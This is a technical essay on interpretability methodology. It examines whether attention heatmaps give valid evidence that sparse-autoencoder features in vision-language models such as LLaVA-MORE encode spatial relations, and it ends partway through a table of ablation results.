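# Attention heatmaps as evidence about spatial-relation features in vision-language models

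## How an attention heatmap is made

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question, and answers in text. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks arrive at their outputs, sometimes report finding something inside a VLM that represents a spatial relation, such as "left of" or "above". They often include an attention heatmap, which is a copy of the input image with colour laid over it. The colour is bright where an attention head, one small unit of the network, placed a large weight and dark where it placed a small one. Suppose the question is whether the cup is left of the bottle, and the bright patches fall on those two objects. How well this supports the claim that the model is working out the relation depends on what the colours represent, and researchers make many choices in turning the model's numbers into the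 finished picture.

### From an image to tokens

Most VLMs whose internals researchers study have three components: a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network between the two called a projector or adapter. The open LLaVA models have this design. In *LLaVA-MORE*, Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues (2025) trained a family of these models with different encoders and language models. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) looked for spatial features in one member of that family, which joins the CLIP image encoder to the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1.

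The encoder divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. (Naghashyar and colleagues give the number as 575, which does not fit the grid.) The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Information passes between patches during encoding, so each vector also contains something about the patch's surroundings. The projector then converts each patch vector into an image token, a vector in the format that the language model uses for words. The question follows the image tokens as text tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the language model processes the whole sequence.

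Cocchi and colleagues first trained the projector on 558,000 captioned images, then trained the projector and language model together on questions and instructions about images. They left the encoder unchanged throughout. The language model had learned to handle text long before it received any image tokens.

Heatmaps are easy to make for LLaVA because its projector keeps one token per patch, in order, so token 1 is the top left corner of the image and token 25 begins the second row. Some other VLMs use a resampler, which condenses the patches into a smaller set of tokens. These tokens are hard to trace back to places in the image, according to *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024).

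### What an attention head does

The language model is a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The layers contain feed-forward networks, which process each position separately, and attention heads, which are the only components that move information between positions. An image patch can therefore affect the vector at the last word of the question only if attention heads carry information from the patch's position to that word's.

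Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) gave the formula for a head in *Attention Is All You Need*:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices learned in training to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The tables Q, K and V hold these vectors, one row per position. To get the attention weights for one token, called the reading position, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every position. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and a large one means a good match. QKᵀ is the table of all these products, where ᵀ turns the rows of K into columns so that the two tables can be multiplied.

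Here d is the number of entries in a query or key. If the entries behave like independent random numbers with variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and dividing it by √d brings the variance back to 1. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by one more matrix, and adds the output to the residual stream at the reading position.

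Language models apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every position after the reading position to minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero. In LLaVA the image comes before the question, so image tokens can't receive any information from the question. A heatmap meant to depend on the question must therefore show attention from a text position.

Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head reads, which the attention weights determine, is separable from what it copies from there, which depends on the value and output matrices. A heatmap shows only the weights, so experiments are needed to test whether they measure what the head took from the image.

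### What a feature is

Heads are part of the architecture, and anyone can list them. Features take more work. A residual-stream vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, and on the superposition hypothesis the network packs many more concepts than that into it, each as a direction and not as a single entry. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to unpack them. It takes a vector x from the residual stream and computes

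f = ReLU(Ex + b), and then x̂ = Df + c.

The encoder matrix E has one row per feature, which serves as that feature's detector. ReLU sets negative results to zero. The list f holds the activations, one number per feature, nearly all of them zero. The decoder matrix D has one column per feature, which is that feature's direction, and b and c are constant offsets. Training brings x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping only a few activations nonzero, either by penalizing large activations or by keeping the K largest and setting the rest to zero. If training succeeds, the vector at a token can be written as something like 2.1 times the "above" direction plus 0.8 times the "cup" direction plus a few more. A feature's direction is the same wherever it occurs, and its activation gives its strength at that token. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B,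 with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each, and Naghashyar and colleagues adapted SAEs from this collection to their VLM.

A feature is a direction at one position, while a head connects positions. The most direct picture of a feature is a firing map, in which the colour of each patch shows how active the feature is there. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) draws such maps for features of the CLIP encoder by multiplying each image patch by the activation at that patch. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) highlights patches in much the same way. If a feature is active on the words of a question, its firing map over the image is blank. An attention heatmap can still highlight image patches in that case, but it shows a head, so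 somebody has to show that the head is related to the feature.

### Drawing the map

An attention heatmap starts with a feature and its exemplars, the inputs that activate it most strongly. The researcher runs a large set of images and questions through the model, ranks them by the feature's activation, and keeps the top few. Each token has its own activation, so the researcher needs a rule for combining these into one score per input. Lim and colleagues, for instance, count the patches on which the feature is active.

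The next choice is which attention heads to use. One option is to average the weights of all heads, which *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (2024) describes as a widely used method of visual explanation. But in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the average map of the model LLaVA-1.5-7B was sparse and noisy, while a few single heads gave maps that were consistently bright on the object named in the text. The best was head 24 of layer 14 (L14H24). Most researchers who want a legible map will therefore pick a single head, and they need a criterion for picking it.

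An attention heatmap also requires a reading position, the token whose attention to the image is mapped. Kang and colleagues use the last token of the text, reasoning that information flows forward and collects there. If the text ends with a full stop, that token is the full stop. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, measured attention from the first token of the model's answer. Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) built *LVLM-Interpret*, a viewer that averages the weights for one or more answer words selected by the user. A head has a separate set of weights for each reading position, so two maps from the same head and image may look different.

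With 576 image tokens and, say, 35 text tokens up to and including the reading position, the row contains 611 attention weights. The researcher keeps the 576 weights for the image tokens and arranges them in a 24 by 24 grid. These weights add up to at most 1, so their average cannot exceed 1/576, or about 0.0017, and on a colour scale from 0 to 1 the whole grid would usually look black. Researchers therefore usually rescale the weights so that the smallest gets the darkest colour and the largest the brightest.

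Last, the plotting software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and lays it over the photograph, half transparent. The grid can be enlarged by bilinear interpolation, which blends each value gradually into its neighbours. Stan and colleagues use this method for their relevancy maps, which show a different quantity on the same grid, and it also works for attention weights. It produces smooth blobs instead of 14-pixel squares, but the smoothness comes from the software and contains no information about the model.

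### A three-by-three example

Take an image of only nine patches, with a cup in the middle row on the left and a bottle in the middle row on the right. The other seven patches show an empty table. To keep the sums short, let there be a single text token besides, at the reading position. (A token can place weight on itself.)

Suppose heads A and B have the same scores for the image. After division by √d, these are 1.95 for the cup, 1.79 for the bottle and 0 for each of the seven patches of table. Raising e to these powers gives about 7 for the cup, 6 for the bottle and 1 for each patch of table, which add up to 20. In head A, the text token's score is 2.59, which adds about 13.3. The sum over all ten tokens is then 33.3, so the cup gets 7/33.3 = 0.21, the bottle 0.18 and each patch of table 0.03. In head B, the text token's score is 6.89, which adds about 980. The sum is then about 1,000,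 so the cup gets 0.007.

| | Head A: weights | Head B: weights | Either head after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Middle row | 0.21, 0.03, 0.18 | 0.007, 0.001, 0.006 | 1, 0, 0.83 |
| Bottom row | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Total on the image | 0.60 | 0.02 | lost |

The rescaled value of a weight a is (a − min)/(max − min). The bottle's rescaled weight is (0.18 − 0.03)/(0.21 − 0.03) = 0.83 in head A and (0.006 − 0.001)/(0.007 − 0.001) = 0.83 in head B. Every weight in head B is one thirtieth of its counterpart in head A, and rescaling cancels that factor. Dividing by the largest weight alone would also cancel it. The two heatmaps are therefore identical, even though 60% of head A's attention is on the image and only 2% of head B's is, with the remaining 98% on a word.

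Enlarging adds a smaller distortion. The middle patch of the middle row has a rescaled value of 0, but bilinear interpolation blends it with the bright patches on both sides, so the value shown at the border between cup and table is about 0.5. A reader may see a faint band stretching from one object towards the other, which comes from the interpolation and not from the head's attention.

Heads like B are common. Chen and colleagues found that when LLaVA-1.5 answers a set of spatial questions, image tokens make up about 90% of the sequence but get only about 10% of the attention, averaged over all heads. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) also reports that answer tokens in state-of-the-art VLMs place a small fraction of their attention on the image. Kang and colleagues averaged each head's total attention to the image over 1,000 image-text pairs, and most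 heads had low averages. They sorted the heads by this value and discarded every head below the point where the curve bends most sharply, which was 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Head A would pass this cut-off and head B would not, even though their heatmaps look the same.

A head with a low total may still be useful, and a higher total is not necessarily better. When Chen and colleagues raised the scores of all image tokens by a constant, the model's answers to spatial questions did not improve. But the total is a basic fact about the head, and it is easy to show. An author can print the number beside the picture or draw all heads on one colour scale. On a scale from 0 to 0.21, head B's map would be almost uniformly dark.

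### Why a relation is harder to picture than an object

A cat occupies a region of the image, so it is easy to see when a head said to pick out cats attends to the wrong place. Kang and colleagues measured how much their heads' attention maps overlapped with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The maps of heads that their selection method ranked higher tended to overlap more, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model they tested.

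A spatial relation such as "left of" holds between two objects, so it has no outline that someone could draw. It is not in the pixels of the cup or the bottle, and the strip of table between them would look the same if the two changed places. For most spatial relations, the order of the objects matters. In "the cup is left of the bottle", the cup is the target (the object being located) and the bottle is the reference object. Exchanging them makes the sentence false. A few relations, such as "touching", hold in either order. A heatmap has only one number for each patch, so it cannot record which object has which role. If the cup and the bottle swap places in the nine-patch image and each keeps its weight, the relation reverses, but the map still has two bright patches in the same two squares, one slightly brighter than the other.

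The method of choosing heads can also make relation heads harder to find. Among the heads that pass their cut-off, Kang and colleagues prefer those with low spatial entropy. They mark all patches with above-average weight, group adjacent ones into clusters, and compute −Σ p log p, where p is each cluster's share of the marked patches. A map with a single cluster scores 0. The cup-and-bottle map, with two equal clusters, scores log 2, about 0.69, so it ranks behind a map that is bright on the cup alone. This criterion suits their purpose, which was to find one object, but using it to look for relation heads would select against maps that mark both objects.

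The positions of two objects also don't always determine which spatial relation holds. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) gives the example of a potted plant beside a bench. The plant is on the left from the viewer's perspective, but on the right relative to the bench's own orientation, as a person sitting on it would judge. Both descriptions are correct, and a heatmap that highlights the plant and the bench is consistent with either.

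To separate a relation from its objects, an experimenter needs images that show the same objects in different relations, or at least captions in which the relation alone determines the answer. The Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR) dataset of Liu and colleagues pairs photographs with short captions, such as "The cow is ahead of the person", and labels each pair true or false. It has 10,972 pairs, covering 66 relations and 6,940 photographs. Annotators saw two photographs with the same two kinds of object and chose a relation that made the caption true of one and false of the other. For the What'sUp dataset, described in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) took 820 photographs of household objects. These form 205 sets of four, each showing the same two objects in four arrangements, such as a mug on, under, left of and right of a table. The model receives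 one photograph and four captions that differ only in the preposition, and has to pick the correct caption.

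## Heatmaps for relation features in LLaVA-MORE

Naghashyar and colleagues studied what changes inside a language model when further training enables it to answer questions about images. They chose spatial relations as a test case because such questions depend on both the picture and the words. The heatmaps were a secondary part of the study and come at the end of a procedure that selects a few hundred features from about a million. What they can illustrate therefore depends on what that procedure selects for.

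### Finding the features

The method, stage-wise model diffing, compares two versions of a model, in this case Llama 3.1 8B before it was trained on images and the same network after its training as part of LLaVA-MORE. For the first version, Naghashyar and colleagues used the Llama Scope SAEs, one per layer. For the second, they continued training those SAEs on vectors collected by running 50,000 photo-question pairs from VQAv2, a standard question-answering dataset, through LLaVA-MORE. Each SAE keeps 50 features active per token. *MMDiff*, OX-PIXL's public release of its SAEs, has 32,768 features for each of the 32 layers.

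The retrained SAEs start as copies of the old ones, so a feature keeps its number, and one can compare feature 15870 of layer 7 with its earlier version. The comparison would fail if features swapped numbers during retraining. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), from the same group, looked for such swaps in another VLM, PaliGemma 2, and found none in their follow-up, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*.

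Naghashyar and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on all token positions, on image positions only and on text positions only. They measured the share of the variation in the vectors that each SAE failed to reproduce. Averaged over layers, it was 3.2% for all positions, 3.7% for image positions and 0.5% for text positions. In the early layers, the vectors for image tokens differ from the text vectors on which Llama Scope was built. Training on image tokens turned many feature directions so far that they could no longer be meaningfully compared with the old ones. The study therefore uses the text-only SAEs, although text made up only about a tenth of the tokens.

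Two filters then pick out the features that multimodal training seems to have changed. The first uses the cosine between a feature's old and new decoder directions, which is 1 if the direction has not moved. Naghashyar and colleagues keep the quarter of features with the lowest cosines. Because this cut-off is relative, it selects a quarter of the features however little the training changed them. In PaliGemma 2 the cut-off was 0.881, an angle of about 28 degrees. When Batra and colleagues retrained SAEs for that model with a different random seed, the average cosine between the two runs was 0.93, so part of an average feature's rotation is probably due to chance. The ten spatial features that Batra and colleagues reported were more stable, with a cosine of 0.98.

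The second filter is "visual energy", the mean of a feature's squared activation while the model answers questions about images. Nearly half of all features score zero, and a cut-off of about 0.001 removes these and the lowest-scoring of the rest. Naghashyar and colleagues measure visual energy while the model processes a photograph and a question together, so despite its name, the score does not separate activation caused by the image from activation caused by the text. Batra and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Together the filters keep about 5% of the features, or some 51,000.

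Next comes the search for spatial features. Naghashyar and colleagues select the VQAv2 questions that contain words such as "left", "above" or "behind", and compare how often each feature fires on them with how often it fires on VQAv2 questions in general. If p is the share of tokens on which a feature is active, they look at the difference between the two shares and at the odds ratio

[p_spatial / (1 − p_spatial)] / [p_general / (1 − p_general)].

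A feature that fires on 12% of tokens in the spatial set and 4% in the general set has a difference of 0.08 and an odds ratio of about 3.3. Both would pass the follow-up's thresholds of 0.05 and 3.

A feature that detects the word "left" would also respond to the spatial set, because the questions in that set contain such words. To remove these features, Naghashyar and colleagues take the inputs that activate a feature most, keep the images, and replace the questions with neutral prompts. They discard features that stop firing. Their sample prompt, "Describe the positions of objects in the image", is not very neutral, because a feature for talk about location in general could fire on the word "positions". Batra and colleagues wrote five new prompts without direction words, such as "Describe how the items are arranged." About 60% of the spatial candidates passed, but a feature needs to stay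 active on only one of the five prompts, and all five ask about arrangement in some way. The filter also changes only the question, so a feature can pass without depending on what the image shows.

For LLaVA-MORE, 711 features remain. Naghashyar and colleagues examined some of these further and matched them to relations using the VSR captions that activated them most strongly. For example, they matched feature 15870 of layer 7 to "above" and feature 23874 of layer 12 to "left of". They also removed some of these features one at a time and recorded lower accuracy on VSR, so their evidence for the features does not depend on heatmaps.

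### The pictures

Naghashyar and colleagues chose which heads to draw using attribution patching, a fast estimate of how much each head contributes to a feature. One variant used gradients from the run with the real image, and the other used gradients from a run where an average token replaced every image token. For three features, they list the top three heads under each variant and show heatmaps of the strongest heads on exemplars from VQAv2 and VSR.

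| Feature | Relation | Top heads, real-image gradients | Top heads, average-token gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, 10748 | in front of | L13H1, L12H12, L13H18 | L13H18, L5H17, L13H1 |
| Layer 20, 22247 | at the back of | L12H12, L13H18, L13H1 | L13H1, L13H18, L14H31 |
| Layer 7, 15870 | above | L5H17, L6H5, L0H31 | L5H17, L2H5, L2H6 |

L13H1 and L13H18 appear in all four lists for the two later features. These features represent opposite or nearly opposite relations, which suggests that a heatmap of either head will not show which of the two the model has detected.

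The figure in the main text focuses on one head, L13H1. The top row shows its heatmaps for several questions about one thing being "on top of" another, and the bright patches fall on the regions that the questions concern. The middle row shows the same images and questions with heads from the bottom of the ranking, whose maps highlight no particular region. The bottom row shows L13H1 with unrelated questions, and the relevant regions no longer light up. An appendix has more maps from bottom-ranked heads for the three features in the table, and these are also diffuse or miss the relevant regions.

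Both comparisons are useful, since many papers show heatmaps with no control. The bottom-ranked heads show that not every head produces a tidy map on these images, but they are a weak control. The attribution score depends on how much a head's output changes when average tokens replace the image, so a head that attends only to text is likely to score near zero, and there is no reason to expect a good map from it. A stricter comparison would use heads that attend strongly to the objects in the question but still score low for the feature. If their maps looked just like L13H1's, the tidy pattern would have little to do with whether a head drives the feature.

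The unrelated questions show that L13H1's map depends on the text, so the head doesn't simply mark whatever is large and central. Naghashyar and colleagues conclude that the head "does not spuriously activate". But a head is never off, because its attention weights add up to 1 for every question. If it puts less weight on the two objects, it must put more on other patches or the text. An unrelated question also drops both the relation and, usually, the objects, so a head that finds whatever objects the question mentions would pass this control as easily as a head for "on top of". Keeping the cup and the table in the question and changing only "on top of" to "next to" would distinguish between the two.

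Another figure by Naghashyar and colleagues shows individual high-scoring heads on one image with a range of custom questions, some spatial and some not. In both cases, the heads mark sensible regions, such as a salient object or an attribute relevant to the question. They take this as a sign that the heads reliably carry information about space and meaning. The result fits at least as well with heads that attend to whatever the question is about, whether or not it involves a relation.

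### Text in images as a parallel case

Naghashyar and colleagues repeated the procedure for features that respond to writing in a photograph. Using images with legible text, they compared questions such as "What does the sign say?" with general ones, and kept the features that still fired under neutral requests to describe the image. Their example is feature 25568 of layer 25, which is active for lettering on shopfronts and clothes. The attention heatmaps of its top heads are bright on the characters.

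The heatmaps for text and relation features look alike, but the text maps are easier to check. Lettering has a place in the image, so a reader can see whether the bright patches cover what the feature is said to represent. For "on top of", the bright patches cover a cup and a table, which are the related objects and not the relation itself. The method's success on text makes it more credible that these heads locate relevant regions, but it does not support the further claim that a head has detected a relation.

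### What the authors conclude

Naghashyar and colleagues conclude from the scores and maps that a small set of heads in the middle layers drives the spatial features, that these heads often attend to meaningful regions, and that the same heads recur across related relations. In an earlier version, which they presented at NeurIPS 2025, they write that these heads "causally activate" the features. They are more cautious in the limitations section of the 2026 version, where they call for more detailed ablation and steering studies to establish causality and note that the work covers a single model.

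They also propose two uses for the maps. One is to check whether the top heads attended to the right regions in images where the model answered wrongly. The other is to give the maps to a language model that writes descriptions of features, so that the heatmaps would help produce the interpretation as well as illustrate it.

### The missing reading position

Naghashyar and colleagues do not state which reading position their heatmaps show, or whether they averaged over several. The follow-up by Batra and colleagues reprints the heatmaps and does not state this either. It does say that the attribution scores combine all text positions after the image, but a score pooled over a dozen positions does not identify which of them was used for the heatmaps.

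The choice of token could change what the maps mean. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) traces how information moves through LLaVA-type VLMs. In the lower layers, general information about the image moves into the positions of the question's words. In the middle layers, information about particular objects moves to the words that concern them. The combined result moves to the last position, where the model produces its answer, only in the higher layers. Layer 13 of 32 is roughly in the middle, so if LLaVA-MORE works the same way, a map drawn from the word "cup" in that layer should be bright on the cup, whether or not the question contains a relation. A map from the last token might show little.

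Averaging attention maps over the question's words can also mislead. Suppose the question is "Is the cup on top of the table?", and the head places 0.30 of its weight on the cup when reading from "cup" and 0.30 on the table when reading from "table", with nothing on the other object in either case. The average of the two maps has 0.15 on each object, so both look equally bright. A reader will naturally assume that the head combined information about them, although no position received information about both. The map from "on" or "top" might be more informative, or it might be blank. One line in the caption would be enough to state whether the heatmap is an average or comes from a single word, and which word.

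### A feature fires, a head attends

Only attention heads attend, so it is imprecise to describe a feature in such a figure as "attending" to a cup and a table. For a question of 12 tokens about an image of 576 patches, a text feature has 12 activations, one per token, while a single head has 12 × 576 = 6,912 weights on the image. A heatmap laid over the photograph must therefore show the head's weights, because the text feature has no values for image patches.

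The SAEs in this study learned from text positions alone, so a relation feature from LLaVA-MORE may be active at "top" or at the question mark, but it has no location in the image. One could run the SAE on the image tokens and colour the patches by the result, but its training loss excluded those positions. Training therefore did not ensure that its features describe image vectors well, especially in the early layers, where image and text vectors differ most. The heatmap comes from an attention head instead. It may show where information that reached the feature came from, but only if that head supplied the information.

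Features of SAEs trained on image patches, by contrast, do have firing maps, like those that Lim and colleagues draw for CLIP. These maps are often ragged. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports that ordinary SAEs, which treat every patch separately, learn features that cover an object only in scattered pieces. It proposes an SAE that takes neighbouring patches into account. On vectors from the image encoder DINOv2, this SAE learned features that cover coherent regions. Even a ragged firing map is a direct record of the feature, which a tidy map of L13H1 is not.

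Layer order also limits which features a head can affect. Each SAE in the study works on a layer's output, which includes what that layer's heads have added, so within a single pass through the network a head can affect features in its own layer and later ones, but not earlier ones. L13H1 can drive the "in front of" feature in layer 15 and the "at the back of" feature in layer 20, but not the "above" feature in layer 7. The top head for "above" is L5H17 under both variants of the attribution method.

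The main figure presents L13H1 as a head for "on top of", but the four features that Naghashyar and colleagues list for "above" or "on top of" in their ablation results are in layers 7, 10, 11 and 12. These layers all come before L13H1, so the head cannot affect those features and its heatmap cannot show how they arise. The head could still drive a feature for the same relation in layer 13 or later, and some of the 711 features may well fit that description.

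### The inference in five premises

Naghashyar and colleagues offer the heatmaps as one of several kinds of support, and they do not explain how an attention head's heatmap is evidence for a claim about a feature. Readers usually fill in that step themselves. They see bright patches on a cup and a table, read that a feature represents "on top of", and conclude that the model is attending to the relation. That conclusion depends on five premises, and the heatmap can look the same when any one of them is false.

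1. **The feature responds to the relation in the image.** It must not merely respond to spatial words in the question, or to objects that often occur in that relation, such as cups and tables.

2. **The head shown drives the feature.** It has to sit in the feature's own layer or an earlier one, and what it writes at the text position has to change the feature's activation there.

3. **The head's weights mark the positions it took information from.** A large weight on a value vector that adds almost nothing to the feature would still make a bright patch.

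4. **Those positions hold what is visible there.** By layer 13 the token for a patch of the cup has passed through the image encoder and thirteen layers of the language model, all of which can mix in information from other patches. The colour goes on the cup because of the token's place in the grid, whatever the token now contains.

5. **The pattern reflects the relation and not only the two objects.** A head that looks up every object named in the question would produce the same bright cup and bright table for "on top of", "under" and "beside".

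## Whether the feature responds to the relation in the image

When we call feature 15870 an "above" feature, we claim that it activates because one object in the image is higher than another. Readers usually first see such a feature through its exemplars, which are a sensible place to start looking for its meaning. But exemplars are weak evidence for one meaning over another, and a feature that seems to represent a relation has unusually many other possible meanings.

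### What exemplars leave open

Five exemplars that show one thing on top of another could belong to a feature for that relation, or to a feature that responds only to tables, to vertical layouts, or to the phrase "on top of". In such photographs, the upper object tends to be small and the lower one broad and flat, like a cup on a table. The two usually touch, and one is higher in the frame. Because each exemplar is an image with a text, the phrase may well appear in all five.

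Ranking inputs by activation also shows only those that activate the feature most strongly. Five exemplars are fewer than one in 2,000 of the pairs in VSR. If all five show one object on top of another, then strong activation goes with "on top of", but they don't show how often the feature is inactive for that relation or how often it is moderately active for "beside".

The examples that activate a feature most can look consistent and still be misleading, as *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed with an early language model. The researchers looked up the sentences that most activated each of several neurons, where a neuron is a single entry of the vector that BERT computes for a sentence. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about what a song meant. Those from Wikipedia were about events on a particular date,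 and those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each set alone would have supported a confident label, but the three labels would have been unrelated.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them which were exemplars. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 14% of the sets drawn at random, and 82% of the sets for random directions, which there is no reason to think the model uses. This is partly because similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction come from some cluster of related sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so a new dataset supplies a different cluster. They advise checking an interpretation on several datasets.

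Naghashyar and colleagues partly meet that standard, since they take exemplars from both VQAv2 and VSR. But every VSR caption states a spatial relation, so the top VSR captions for any direction will be about space, and they may share a relation by chance. Comparing the exemplars for feature 15870 with those for a few random directions would show how much evidence a shared relation provides. SAE features may do better than BERT's neurons, because training makes each feature active on few inputs, but someone would have to measure that.

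In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could use the exemplars of an image encoder's SAE feature to predict which new images would activate it more. They showed the model the exemplars, with colour marking where the feature was active, and asked it to choose between two new images that were similar overall but activated the feature to very different degrees. The model chose correctly 61% to 75% of the time, depending on the dataset and encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding images that barely activated the feature raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points. Gu and colleagues also turned features up and down and decoded the results into pictures, which raised accuracy further in seven of eight settings, by at most 2 points. The exemplars of one feature showed birds with pale tails, which left it unclear whether the colour, the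 pose or being in flight mattered. Turning the feature up whitened the tail, which suggests that the colour mattered.

These scores are low partly because Gu and colleagues chose difficult pairs. But a relation feature poses the same difficulty, since images showing "above" and "below" can differ only in how two objects are arranged.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that the patch where a CLIP feature is most active often accompanies the feature's activation without causing it. One feature that looked like a detector of open mouths also depended on eyes and a nose.

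### Words that accompany a relation

The relation features in LLaVA-MORE were selected by contrasting spatial questions with questions in general. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined the same kind of selection in text-only models. They compared texts containing step-by-step reasoning with texts without it, and kept the 100 features that differed most. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature, such as "wait", into texts without reasoning. This was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples, such as paraphrases that kept the reasoning but did not activate the feature, and no feature passed every test.

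Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a behaviour takes many forms but usually comes with one fixed cue. An SAE can represent the cue with a single strong activation, but it needs many weak activations to represent the varied forms of the behaviour, and the penalty on activations pushes these to zero. The SAE therefore tends to learn features for the cue rather than for the behaviour.

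A spatial relation such as "above" is a single word in text but can appear in many different ways in a photograph. An insertion test would usefully supplement the neutral-prompt filter. For example, one could show the model a price tag and ask, "Is the price above ten dollars?" If the feature fires as strongly there as on its exemplars, it is probably responding to the word.

### A swapped pair

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the thing under test. For example, two photographs can show the same shelves, one with a cup on the upper shelf and a bottle on the lower, the other with the two swapped. If the model is asked "Is the cup above the bottle?" about both, the objects, the vertical layout and the wording are the same, so none of them can explain a difference in the feature's activation. Two more questions about the first photograph rule out other explanations.

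| What the feature responds to | Cup on top: "Is the cup above the bottle?" | Bottle on top: "Is the cup above the bottle?" | Cup on top: "Is the bottle above the cup?" | Cup on top: "Is the cup below the bottle?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target is above the reference object | high | low | low | high |
| The word "above" | high | high | high | low |
| Two objects in a vertical arrangement | high | high | high | high |
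| A cup high in the image | high | low | high | high |
| The answer is "yes" | high | low | low | low |

Exemplars resemble the first column, where all five features look the same. In the first three columns, the target is above the reference object exactly when the correct answer is "yes", so the last column adds a case where this doesn't hold.

The experimenter also has to measure the activation at "bottle" or later in the question. Under the causal mask, the vector at "above" contains nothing about the word "bottle", which comes after it. With only two objects in view, the model might infer the reference object earlier, but it hasn't processed both names until it reaches "bottle".

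In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) tested models' answers with both kinds of exchange. They exchanged the objects in the scene (an object-location swap) or in the question (a target/reference role reversal). Two text-only models, given scenes in words, scored 50% by nearly always answering "left" or "above", but scored 0% when they had to answer both members of a pair correctly. With images, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 89% of the What'sUp questions correctly but got both answers right in only 78% of the object-location pairs.

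Suitable images are harder to find than suitable questions. VSR matches photographs of the same two kinds of object, but the backgrounds and viewpoints differ. In the What'sUp pairs, only one of the objects moves, so a feature that tracked the mug's position and ignored the table would pass. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, solved this by pasting two cut-out objects onto a plain background, so that two images can have objects in the same two places and differ only in which object is where. They chose "above" and "below" over "on" and "under" because gravity makes some versions of "on" far more likely than others, such as a mug on a table rather than a table on a mug. The resulting images are artificial, but *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that unmodified natural images can't currently supply pairs that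 differ in exactly one factor.

A result from Mostajabdaveh and Zhou shows why the swap matters. They tested ten image encoders that, like CLIP, summarize an image in one vector. From that vector, a simple classifier could distinguish almost perfectly between two objects side by side and two objects one above the other. For nine of the ten encoders, however, it barely beat chance at identifying which of two side-by-side objects was on the left. A representation can therefore record the axis along which two objects are arranged but almost nothing about their order. The separate patch vectors did retain the order, and LLaVA models use those vectors, so this failure doesn't limit what LLaVA-MORE can represent. Naghashyar and colleagues report no swapped-pair test of their features.

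### Removing the feature

They do report ablations, which provide stronger evidence than exemplars because they intervene on the model. If y is the residual-stream vector at a text token and v is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, the ablation replaces y with

y − (yᵀv)v.

The dot product yᵀv measures how much of y lies along v, and the subtraction removes that part. Naghashyar and colleagues did this only at the text tokens. They measured accuracy on VSR captions for the feature's relation and on general yes/no questions from VQAv2. As a control, they ablated random features from the same layer.

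The paper's two tables of results differ slightly. The drop for "left of", for example, is 9.1 points in the main text and 10.2 in the appendix. The figures below come from the appendix, which covers more features and gives the number of captions. All changes are in percentage points.

| Relation | Layer and feature | VSR captions | Change on VSR | Change on general questions | Change with random features |
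|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above | 7, 15870 | 341 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| across from | 11, 27061 | 94 | −13.3 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| below | 9, 15404 | 277 | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| under | 7, 6986 | 589 | −10.9 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| left of | 12, 23874 | 210 | −10.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| at the right side of | 14, 17873 | 480 | −10.0 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
| beside | 18, 29948 | 188 | −8.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| at the back of | 23, 4060 | 94 | −5.9 | −0.7 | −1.1 |

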